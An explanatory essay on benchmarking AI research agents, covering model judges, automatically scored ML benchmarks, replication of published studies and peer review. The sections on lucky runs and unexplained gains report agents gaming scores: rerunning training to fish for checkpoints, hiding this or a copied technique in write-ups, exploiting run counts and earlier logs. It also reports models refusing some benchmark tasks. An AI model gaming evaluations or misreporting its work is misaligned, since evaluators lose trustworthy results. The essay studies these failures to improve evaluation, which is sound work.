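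A judge with this record could be good enough to compare two AI scientists over a hundred papers, but a verifier has the harder task of deciding whether a single paper is sound.

The experts weren't a firm standard either. Two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports 55.0% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as disagreement, and the judge matched the experts almost as often, 51.6% of the time. The experts disagreed partly because they valued different things. For example, one expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Even though these reports were much shorter than a typical study, there was often no agreed verdict for the judge to match.

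The model judge matched experts' preferences less closely when the experts knew the topic better. When experts assessed answers to existing questions in or near their own field, the judge's overall score matched their preferences at 0.50. When they wrote the questions themselves, on topics they knew very well, the figure was 0.25. These tests used only 60 and 75 pairs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, a model judge's scores are closer to the preferences of a well-informed colleague than to those of the specialist, whose opinion matters most for new research.

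Hwang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with several other judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overall agreement with the experts stayed between 51% and 58%. These models all date from 2025, so a current model might do better, but disagreement between experts limits how much any judge can agree with them.

### Three replies

Many parts of a paper can still be checked. For example, a program can usually find out whether a cited article exists. This makes some penalties possible. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit papers with invented references, although Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported doubts about enforcing it at scale. The system in *DeepFact* (2026) goes further by splitting sentences into small claims and comparing each one with the wider literature, though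 it sometimes misses crucial evidence or an important nuance. A program could also recompute the 72% in the long-document example if it had the saved answers.

Checks like these catch invented sources and wrong numbers, which are part of the validity problem, and they reduce the work of verifying a paper. They don't show whether the claims form a sound argument, and the recomputed 72% would be correct even if the software had cut the documents. They also don't help with judging novelty, significance or the choice between defensible analyses.

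Another approach is to ask a narrower question. A benchmark that fixes the models, the documents and the measure of accuracy removes most of the reasonable disagreement. Graders also don't have to judge novelty or significance, because whoever set the question has already decided what is worth knowing.

Graders also agree more when they assess something narrower. Hwang and colleagues found that the judge's coverage score agreed with experts' overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, but with the same experts' ratings of coverage on 58.3%. Expert-written rubrics also narrow what graders assess.

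Narrowing the question is probably the most effective of the three replies, but it leaves the choice of question untested. Hidden assumptions also remain, because the software can still cut the documents even when the question about accuracy is precise.

The last reply is that better models will be better checkers. Ma is sceptical for two reasons. Paper mills and careless authors can keep using weak systems even as the best ones improve. Better generators also let one person produce many more papers, each of which even a better checker still has to work through. The first point matters less for a benchmark, whose makers choose the systems they test. The second holds only if checking each paper stays expensive, which could change. Software checked 17 million lines of proof in a day, and Breitner reports that AI models have become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. A strong model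 might also rebuild a paper's argument for a few dollars, which would remove much of the expense.

Such a model could also find some hidden assumptions. It might well flag the possibility that the software had shortened some documents, but the paper wouldn't show whether it had, so the model would have to check the code or rerun the experiment.

When a question has several defensible analyses, there is no single correct paper for a better model to pick. But AI can make it affordable to run many analyses and see how much the answers vary. In the pilot study for *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 Claude Code agents independently tested six hypotheses about market quality on ten years of trading data for a single fund. Most research teams couldn't afford to hire that many human analysts.

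## The case for scoring only what a program can check

If no procedure can settle whether a paper is good, a benchmark can grade the result of the research instead of the paper. Suppose the aim is a better way to train a model. A program can train one model with the new method and another with the old one, then compare their errors on data that neither was trained on.

People who build tests scored by a program want the field to track its progress with them, for good reasons. Graders' tastes don't affect the score, and one program can grade thousands of attempts. Researchers can also give the same test to next year's models or to human experts and compare all the results on one scale. Even *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which proposes a different method, calls automatic verification objective, repeatable and cheap to scale.

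Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, argue for automatic scoring in safety research. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce a single fault in a language model, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When people have to judge an automated researcher's work, its errors can go unnoticed. In this study, the researchers write, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults the team studied and also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents' best methods. Eight hours is a short time for research, but the benchmark allowed a more direct comparison between people and agents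 than any panel of reviewers could have made.

### How the score works

The agent starts with a repository, a folder containing a working project's code. The agent is allowed to edit some files, such as the one that defines the training method, but not the ones that load the test data or compute the score. Without this restriction, the easiest way for the agent to raise its score might be to edit the scoring program.

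The agent then changes the method, runs it on development data, looks at the score and tries again. When time runs out, it submits one version, which the grader runs on test data the agent has never seen. The test data is separate because an agent that tries a hundred variants and keeps the best one will tend to keep one that happens to suit the development data. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) works this way, as does AutoResearchExam, a set of 29 day-long tasks from Bespoke Labs in which the grade also depends on how quickly the agent improves its hidden score.

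Raw results are hard to compare across tasks, since one task may measure accuracy and another speed. Many builders therefore place each result between two known ones:

normalised score = (agent's result − baseline result) ÷ (human result − baseline result)

The baseline is usually the method the agent starts with. An agent that matches the baseline scores 0, and one that matches the human solution scores 1. Scores can also be negative or above 1. The best agent in MLRC-Bench's original results scored 0.093, so it closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the human solution.

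Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* provides an example to work through. The task is a "speedrun", in which the agent has to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in as few training steps as possible. The baseline took 3,290 steps, the human record was 2,600, and Claude Fable 5's best run reached 2,726:

(2,726 − 3,290) ÷ (2,600 − 3,290) = −564 ÷ −690 = 0.817

Fable 5 therefore closed about 82% of the gap. The formula works even though fewer steps are better, because both differences are negative.

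Both ends of the scale can change, though. If people later cut the record to 2,400 steps, the same run would score only 0.63. A score of 0.82 also doesn't mean 82% of the work is done, since the last hundred steps may be much harder to remove than the first hundred.

### How budgets change a score

o1-preview's medal rate in *MLE-bench* (2024) rose from 16.9% with one attempt per task to 34.1% with eight, a smaller gain than it may seem.

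If every attempt on every task had an independent 16.9% chance of a medal, the chance of eight failures in a row would be 0.831⁸, or about 23%. The agent would then have won at least one medal on about 77% of tasks. It did so on less than half that many, so its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. The real pattern was surely less tidy, but even odds on a third of the competitions and no chance on the rest would produce almost exactly the two reported figures. In that case, further attempts would have added almost nothing.

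The higher figure applies if the user can reliably test results, because they can then run the agent eight times and keep the best result. Otherwise they have to rely on a single attempt, and the lower figure applies.

MLE-bench's comparison with people is also only approximate. Zhang and colleagues point out that its makers built many of the hidden tests by splitting the original training data, so the agents and the original competitors didn't take exactly the same test.

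*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving people and agents the same conditions. For each of its seven problems, it provides a starting solution, one to six graphics processors and a way to measure progress. In eight hours, 82% of the experts' attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, but whether they looked better or worse than the experts depended on the time allowed.

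The time budget can also change how models rank. After 24 hours on Prime Intellect's speedrun, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had got down to 3,100 steps and Kimi K3 to 3,125. After about three and a half days, Kimi K3 was ahead, with 2,930 steps to Sol Pro's 3,058.

Fair comparisons with people therefore need human results at several time budgets, but such results are rare. METR (2026) notes that most of the good benchmarks for improving AI training algorithms either have no human baseline or have one only at 8 or 40 hours.

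### Tests built from published research

Newer benchmarks, such as ResearchGym and AIRS-Bench, tend to take their tasks from research papers rather than competitions. Agents seldom beat the target results in either benchmark.

MLS-Bench is designed to separate new methods from ordinary tuning. According to Sina Tech's *Auto-Research「终极大考」* (2026), it has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, and in each, the agent can change only a specific component, such as the rule that updates a model during training. The agent can see the code of at least three strong human methods, including the best known. The weakest of these scores 0 and the strongest 50. The agent's method has to work under at least three conditions, such as different datasets or larger models, so a trick that suits only one dataset earns few points. None of the first five models tested beat the best human methods overall.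 Stronger models have since raised the top score, but it remains low.

*NatureBench* (2026) covers natural science, with 90 tasks from papers in Nature-family journals. The agent gets the data and a description of the problem but not the paper's method, and it has four hours, one graphics processor at most and no web search. The score is the relative gap between the agent's result and the published one:

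g = (agent's result − published result) ÷ |published result|

The sign flips when lower numbers are better. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of twelve models, matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of tasks and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8%.

The second figure may understate what agents can do. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.92, a perfect score is only 8.7% better, so no method could meet the 10% threshold. The time limit also accounts for some of the failures. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.6 received the original paper and instructions to reproduce its method, but came within 5% of the published result on only 30 of the 90 tasks. So an agent can fail a NatureBench task even when it knows a method that works.

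Current models do better on similar tests. FrontierCS 2 takes 48 computer science papers and deletes the code for each one's main contribution. The agent has five hours, without internet access, to write code that outperforms the original. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 22.

FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released on November 19, 2026, gives the agent less guidance. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that the benchmark has 25 machine-learning challenges, each allowing 12 hours and access to Nvidia H100 processors. The agent can't see the criteria for the final grade, so it has to devise its own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. Claude Fable 5.2 came first of five models with an average normalised score of 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5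 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any challenge.

These tests are cheap to grade but increasingly expensive to run. MLS-Bench takes about 700 H100-hours for one full evaluation, so it also offers a 30-task version that takes about 90. A planned benchmark by OpenRSI includes a task that needs 18,432 H100-hours for a single run. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that run would cost about $37,000, enough to pay a human expert to review many papers. Measuring how much results vary by chance would require several runs.

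### Research without a metric

All of these benchmarks need somebody to choose the final metric before the agent starts, which rules out most research. NatureBench started with about 2,500 research articles and kept only those with a machine-learning problem at their core, a quality measure that a program could compute, and complete public data of manageable size. About 200 qualified, and 90 of those passed the later checks. Some papers were rejected only because they had too much data, but many reported laboratory experiments or theory, for which there was nothing to score.

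Even within machine learning, improving a metric is only part of the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* argues that an agent can't work incrementally towards a good choice of hypotheses, or towards a decision about what evidence would settle a question, because no score measures its progress.

FrontierML partly answers this objection, since its agents have to work out what to measure along the way. But its makers still chose the problems and the final criteria. A more modest answer is that a test can be the best instrument for one part of research without covering the rest. Chen and colleagues make this argument, and limit their conclusion to faults that benchmarks can already measure. That seems right to the extent that readers keep to the same limit.

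### Lucky runs

Training the same model twice rarely gives exactly the same result. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. An agent that reports only its best run can therefore make a useless change look like progress.

Agents have inflated their scores without clearly disclosing it in their write-ups. InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, gives an agent 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique, then compares the gain with that of a human technique from a paper the model hasn't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reran nearly identical training runs when they got stuck. Both models recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described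 its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them in its write-up at all.

Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but 15% when the evaluators compared results at equal training times and counted only the changes that the task allowed. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement. These results come from a single paper, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general, but they show how much a measured improvement can depend on what the grader counts.

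The obvious remedy is to repeat the training run. To claim a record in Prime Intellect's speedrun, an agent has to train its model eight times from random starting points that it can't change. The average error then has to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand claims. Prime Intellect adopted rules like this after agents in earlier experiments had manipulated the number of runs to pass the statistical test. An agent that submitted 100 borderline recipes would still have roughly a 10% chance of getting one through by luck, but it would need 800 training runs.

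A hidden final test also helps if the grader retrains the model from scratch, because luck in the first run then doesn't affect the final score. The runs have to be independent, too. ARIA (2026), a British research funder, found that agents would look through the logs of earlier attempts if they could reach them, so it had to isolate each run.

Evaluators can also introduce selection. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, picked the best after 24 hours and let it continue if it looked promising. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can achieve, but Fable 5's 82% comes from a selected run, so a user should not expect it from one attempt.

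### Better numbers without explanations

An agent can make a real improvement without discovering anything new. MLS-Bench normally checks that an agent hasn't just made its network larger. In a test without this check, every model raised its score by adding parameters, and some entries beat the human methods. The gains disappeared when the check was restored. Without it, added capacity would have been mistaken for better algorithms.

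Legitimate gains can be just as uninformative. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved their results in an image-recognition speedrun mainly by training for less time, cutting the 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75. On NatureBench, 45.5% of the valid successes came from turning a scientific problem into a familiar prediction task. None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, although careful experimental work, such as retesting old failures after the recipe had changed, separated the best models from the rest.

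Builders can fairly reply that a better schedule is useful to anyone who wants to train models faster, whether or not it comes with an insight. Tests under several conditions also show whether a gain is general, which is part of what a good explanation would predict, but they can't show where the idea came from. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on InnovationEval, but its training data probably included the human paper, and it worked from a partial copy of that paper's technique without disclosing this.

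To find out how an agent got its score, someone has to look at what it did. Prime Intellect has published the records of all its runs, and Synthetic Sciences has done so for 15 of FrontierML's 25 challenges. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents in 11 scientific fields, includes a stage that audits every run.

Such audits bring back the judgment that automatic scoring was supposed to avoid. NatureBench, for example, lets agents query the hidden scoring program while they work, then uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether they took shortcuts, such as making up outputs or abusing this feedback. Sonnet rejected 13 of GPT-5.5's submissions, and GPT-5.5 matched the published results on three fewer tasks than Opus 4.7. If Sonnet wrongly rejected four submissions that matched the published results, GPT-5.5 should have come first.

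## The case for testing against published results

Most studies end in a finding rather than a score, so a program can't grade them directly. But if the finding is already published, a benchmark can give an AI system the same question and compare its answer with the published one.

A published study supplies a real research problem that scientists thought worth studying, along with an answer that other scientists have examined. The grader only has to check whether the agent reached the known result, not judge whether its paper is good, so a test can cover a whole study from design to conclusion. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *FIRE-Bench* that checking a new finding may take laboratory work or a large study with human experts, whereas for a published finding that work has already been done. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) add in *PaperBenchX* that an AI should be able to reproduce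 known science before anyone trusts it to discover more.

What such a test measures depends on how much of the original study the agent gets to see.

### Rerunning the original code

In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) give the agent most of what it needs to reproduce published results. They took 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, each with its code and data, and set each paper's questions at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 270 tasks. A typical question asks for a model's test accuracy at a certain point in training. At the easiest level, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the answer in it. At the hardest, it gets a file of instructions and has to install the software, work out which command to run and find the result. The researchers ran each paper's code three times and accepted answers within the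 range predicted from those runs.

In 2024 the best agent completed 21% of CORE-Bench's hardest tasks. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5, working in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, completed 78%, and the figure rose to 95% after people rechecked the grading. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the automatic grader rejected good answers on eight tasks, sometimes over tiny rounding differences and sometimes because the agent used a valid method nobody had anticipated. A ninth task needed a dataset that is no longer online, so the team dropped it. Few of these errors were visible when the best agents scored around 20%. Princeton's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now lists the benchmark as solved.

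Agents do about as well on newer material. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) built 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and it got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. This ability is useful to journals that want to check submissions, but it is a small part of research, because the scientists had already designed the studies and written the code.

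### Rebuilding a study from its paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent one of 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference, with some clarifications from the paper's authors but without their code. The agent has to write a program that regenerates the results. The grader then runs that program on a fresh machine, which helps separate real results from numbers the agent typed in.

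The score comes from a rubric in the form of a tree. The root is the whole replication, and its branches are the paper's main contributions. Each branch divides further until a requirement is small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves, and an author of each paper helped to write its tree. Some leaves ask whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. Each leaf scores 1 or 0, and each branch takes the weighted average of whatever is directly below it:

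branch score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose the tree for the study of long documents has two branches, the main experiment (weight 2) and a repeat with longer documents (weight 1):

- Main experiment: the code looks correct (weight 1, pass), the run finishes (weight 1, pass), and accuracy dips in the middle (weight 2, fail). The score is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.50.
- Repeat: the code looks correct (weight 1, pass), the run finishes (weight 1, fail), and the dip appears again (weight 1, fail). The score is 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33.

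The total is (2 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.33) ÷ 3 = 0.44, so this agent scores 44% without reproducing any results. Partial credit makes it possible to track progress on very hard tasks, but the score isn't the share of findings that the agent confirmed. In actual tests, OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full benchmark but 43.4% on a version that grades only the code.

The results from 2025 are now old. The best model in that year's main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%.

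*PaperBenchX*, which appeared in October 2026, tests current models and extends the design beyond machine learning. Its 93 tasks come from 93 papers in 12 research areas across electromagnetics, photonics (the control of light), chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. Agents have to use each field's software, such as simulators for designing antennas. This makes the tasks harder to fake, but it also makes subtle mistakes more likely, since a simulation can run without errors and produce plausible numbers for the wrong physical system. Time limits range from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7.

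When the agent finishes, the grader deletes the agent's outputs, reruns the agent's code offline from a clean start and scores only the evidence that this run produces. The rubrics contain 3,168 criteria in three groups: modelling (is the set-up right?), execution (did the computation finish properly?) and validation (do the results support the paper's claim?). A task counts as fully reproduced if its weighted score is above 90%.

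| Model | Mean score (%) | Validation score (%) | Tasks fully reproduced (of 93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1 | 52.8 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2 | 51.1 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0 | 50.4 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1 | 45.3 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5 | 47.8 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2 | 42.3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8 | 41.7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.5 | 41.1 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8 | 37.1 | 7 |
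| HY3 | 27.5 | 19.7 | 2 |

The order of the top three means little because the model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the same company as the winner, and because Opus 5 did the 12% to 14% of tasks that the two Fable models refused. The low rate of full reproduction is a more reliable result. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no model achieved a full reproduction.

Most of the shortfall is in validation. In 304 attempts the agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of these were full reproductions. In a task about a smartphone with eight antennas, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 both ran genuine simulations and reproduced several secondary results, but neither reproduced the central one, which was how well the antennas accept power at the intended frequency. GPT-6 Astra had recorded one critical length but didn't use it in the simulated antenna. Results also vary by field, from an average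 of 34% on radio filters to 84% on materials science, though the latter has only four tasks.

### Recovering a withheld finding

The paper contains the result the agent is supposed to find, so Wang and colleagues hide the conclusion and the experimental design. They give the agent only a research question, the datasets and the measure of success. The 30 core tasks come from studies of how language models behave.

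A model judge compares the agent's conclusion with the published finding claim by claim, which gives three numbers:

precision = agent's claims that match the finding ÷ all the agent's claims

recall = published claims that the agent recovered ÷ all the published claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer for the long-document study contains four claims: accuracy is high when the fact is at the beginning, it is high when the fact is at the end, it is lowest when the fact is in the middle, and the dip persists in models built for longer inputs. The agent makes five claims. Three match the reference claims about the beginning, end and middle. The other two, that the largest model has no dip and that the wording of the question makes no difference, have no match in the reference answer. Precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60, recall is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and F1 is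 0.90 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67.

F1 penalises both padding and excessive caution. An agent whose only claim was correct would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. The agent in the example also loses marks for its claim about wording, even if that claim is true.

In tests run mostly in August 2025, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average F1, 46.7 out of 100. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9. Results varied a lot between runs. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and a zero would give.

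Agents did best when the question largely determined the experiment, and worst when they had to design a control. One source study tested whether models' medical predictions depend on a patient's race by removing every sign of race from each clinical note, adding back a single label, and comparing the predictions for different labels. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race, so they couldn't isolate the label's effect. Claude Code scored zero on all three runs.

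*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, applies the same idea to natural science. It has 40 tasks in ten fields: astronomy, chemistry, earth science, energy, information science, life science, materials, mathematics, neuroscience and physics. The agent receives a question, related papers and raw data, and writes a full report. Experts turn the key results of a target paper, hidden from the agent, into a weighted rubric, which GPT-5.1 uses to score the report. In one astronomy task, the agent uses measurements of two black holes to work out which masses a hypothetical particle can't have. Summarising the measurements correctly carries 20% of the weight, and calculating the excluded masses 30%.

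The scale runs from 0 to 100, and a report that matches the target paper scores 50. Higher scores are for stronger evidence than the paper's own, so the published result isn't a ceiling. All seven agents fell well short of 50:

| Agent | Overall | Physics | Chemistry | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 21.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| EvoScientist | 18.8 | 35.0 | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| Codex CLI | 18.4 | 31.1 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
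| OpenClaw | 16.6 | 27.6 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| ResearchClaw | 16.3 | 30.1 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| ARIS Codex | 13.6 | 24.7 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Nanobot | 12.8 | 19.4 | 6.2 | 3.3 |

Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the others on GPT-5.4, so the table compares combinations of agent and model. An older version of EvoScientist scored 15.5. Taking the best agent on each task raises the average only to about 25. The team also gave the same simple set of tools to seventeen models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and Qwen families. Their averages ranged from 12.4 for Grok 4.3 to 20.7 for Claude Opus 4.7, though stronger models have come out since.

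The reports looked much better than they were. All seven agents scored above 70 for professionalism, a separate rating that had little to do with the rubric score. On a physics task about estimating how accurately a quantum computer runs random circuits, OpenClaw had the highest score of any agent, but it was only 27.45. It found the obvious trend, that accuracy falls as circuits get deeper, but left out most of the cross-checks and the entire error model that supported the paper's estimates.

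### Studies with several claims

An average over a rubric can't show whether an agent established any particular claim. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks each claim separately. It divided a published study into ten required claims and fixed a criterion for each before any system ran. The study presents a method for decoding movement from recordings of brain activity, and its main claim holds only if the decoder beats every baseline on all three subjects. Nine systems each worked twice through seven stages, from literature review to finished paper.

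When scores were averaged over both runs and two model judges, every system scored lower on running experiments (overall mean 42.2) than on planning them (60.9). In the first run, the systems met 14 of 90 required claims, and none met more than four. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each reported success on eight claims, but Astra met four and Sol met three. Sol had met all three within about 16 minutes of starting its experiments, and most of its reported successes came later. It made six successive attempts at the main claim, which raised its accuracy on one subject from 0.49 to 0.54 but never met the criterion.

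Some of the agents' problems began in planning, before they ran any experiments. When three of the agents received the paper's plans instead of using their own, their execution scores rose by 19 to 31 points. Better plans probably explain part of that gain, but the rubric follows the paper, so agents that work from its plans may also earn marks for resembling it.

The exact counts are uncertain. Claude Opus 5 accepted the 14 claims, but GPT-6 Astra accepted only five from the same first run. The evidence also comes from very few studies. On a second paper, the systems met 25 of 88 claims.

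### Answers the model may remember

When the answers are already published, a model may have seen them in training, a problem known as contamination. Wang and colleagues compared tasks from before and after each model's training cutoff and found no consistent advantage for the older ones. On hard tasks, an agent using GPT-5 averaged 22.6 before the cutoff and 31.0 after it. But each group in these comparisons had at most eight tasks, too few to reliably detect a moderate effect.

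Alizadeh and colleagues removed identifying details from the papers' code and data, then asked the agents to name each study. Claude Code gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for 11.1% of papers. This makes widespread recall unlikely, though a model can remember a finding without being able to identify its source.

Rerunning the agent's code is a better safeguard against recalled answers. *PaperBenchX* lets agents see the published numbers, because a number earns no credit unless the agent's own workflow regenerates the evidence for it. *FIRE-Bench* grades only the written conclusion, so an agent could score well by running a perfunctory experiment and writing what it remembered. A control like the one in *DiscoveryBench*, where a model guesses without seeing any data, would measure how well an agent could score from memory alone.

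Agents can also look up the answer. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites, such as those hosting the papers' original code, and disqualified 10 of 646 runs. *PaperBenchX* has published 12 of its tasks and kept the other 81 hidden, which keeps the rubrics for those 81 private, though the source papers are still public.

Contamination inflates agents' scores, so it's a reason to distrust high ones, but it can't explain why agents score only around 20 on *ResearchClawBench*.

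### Sound methods that lose marks

A low score may also mean that the agent answered the question well by a different method. *ResearchClawBench* sorted the failures in 280 runs, and one of the main categories was a protocol, baseline or data-processing method that differed from the target paper's. Many of those differences were surely mistakes. But competent teams of human analysts also make different choices with the same data, and a rubric built from one team's paper would mark some of the others down.

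Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that testing against published results rarely penalizes agents for reasonable answers. They sorted the claims that didn't match the published findings, and only 4.5% to 10.9%, depending on the agent, were plausible alternatives. Most of the rest contradicted the finding or had nothing to do with the question. But they assumed that the published findings were correct, so a claim that contradicted one for good reasons would be counted as an error.

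One remedy is to list acceptable alternatives in advance. *PaperBenchX* has experts do this for each task, but it only helps with the alternatives they think of. The corrections to *CORE-Bench* suggest that stronger agents will find others, even on tasks that only involve rerunning code. People could recheck a few of those answers by hand, but rechecking thousands of criteria would be very expensive.

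The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) describes a more ambitious remedy, a planned benchmark that would test whether agents make consistent, justified and transparent choices between equally defensible analyses. If it works, a grader could assess an agent's reasons for choosing a method instead of how closely the method matches one paper.

### Published results that are wrong

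The published results used as an answer key may be wrong. Siegel and colleagues looked at 28 machine-learning papers from a 2022 reproducibility challenge, all with code and data, and found that only 18 were completely reproducible.

Benchmark builders mostly deal with this by selecting papers carefully. *CORE-Bench* includes a paper only if its code gives stable results, but stable results can still support a false conclusion. The *PaperBenchX* experts go further and build a working version of each study themselves before they admit it as a task. This took more than 1,000 hours. A working version shows that the evidence can be regenerated, but not that the finding would hold in new data.

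*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) contains 39 studies from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had tried to replicate with new data. Each team had written down its criteria for success in advance. Twenty studies met the criteria and 19 didn't, so an agent that trusts every paper will be wrong about half the time. The agent has to extract the claim, look for new data, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the finding holds. A model judge also gives partial credit at 3,128 checkpoints.

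An agent using GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team on 76.9% of the studies, against 66.7% for o3 and 48.7% for GPT-5 mini. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent had the human team's data and code. Its agreement with the humans fell when it had to write the code itself. Finding the data was harder still: on the 19 studies that tested this, GPT-5 found every source it needed for only three. (The agents received the data for the later stages anyway, so that a failed search wouldn't ruin everything after it.)

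Seeing the paper can also make an agent worse at recognising a bad result. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code correctly identified them as impossible every time without the paper, but only 63.3% of the time with it, when it tended to report the published number instead. Codex fell from 100% to 90%. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the drop is a good reason to withhold the published conclusion when the aim is an independent check.

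### Questions that somebody else chose

These benchmarks also fix the question in advance. Wang and colleagues leave more for the agent to work out by giving it a broader question than the original experiment addressed, but they still choose that question knowing what the study found.

Benchmark builders also need studies that agents can repeat quickly and with few resources. The core experiments in *FIRE-Bench* have to run within 24 hours on modest hardware, those in *CORE-Bench* within 45 minutes, and *ResearchClawBench* leaves out anything that needs a laboratory. Agents therefore rarely have to decide whether a long or resource-intensive experiment is worth running.

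An agent that outdoes the original paper can score above 50 on the *ResearchClawBench* scale. But a rubric written around known results may not give credit for a new one, and *ResearchClawBench* acknowledges that judging truly new conclusions will require more reliable methods.

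## The case for peer review, by people or by language models

Scientists already judge new results by peer review. A journal or conference sends each manuscript to a few experts, who criticise it and recommend whether to accept it. Reviewers need no reference answer or metric, and they can consider things that a benchmark usually fixes in advance, including whether the question was worth asking. People who favour this approach think an AI scientist should face the same test as human scientists. If reviewers don't know which papers came from a machine, they should hold all of them to the same standard. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) calls blind review perhaps "the ultimate and fairest test" of an AI scientist's work.

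But reviewers are scarce. Submissions to three leading AI conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) rose from 17,051 in 2020 to 45,354 in 2025, and *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) estimates almost 74,000 for 2026. Supporters therefore add that a language model can review papers, once somebody has shown that its verdicts match human decisions. Such a model could grade thousands of machine-written papers that no person would have time to read.

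### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

The best-known attempt to pass this test is The AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners. The first version relied on a template of working code. The later version, which produced the workshop papers, writes its own code without a template and explores many experiments at once.

It does this with a tree search in which each node is one experiment, with its code, results and figures. If the code crashes, or a model that can read images finds a fault in a figure, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it. Otherwise it can build variations on the node. The search has four stages: getting a prototype to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing components one at a time to see what each contributes. At the end of each stage, a model picks the best node as the starting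 point for the next. The whole process, including writing the paper, takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

The team sent three of these papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomed studies of ideas that had failed. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold and put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The team judged one of the papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

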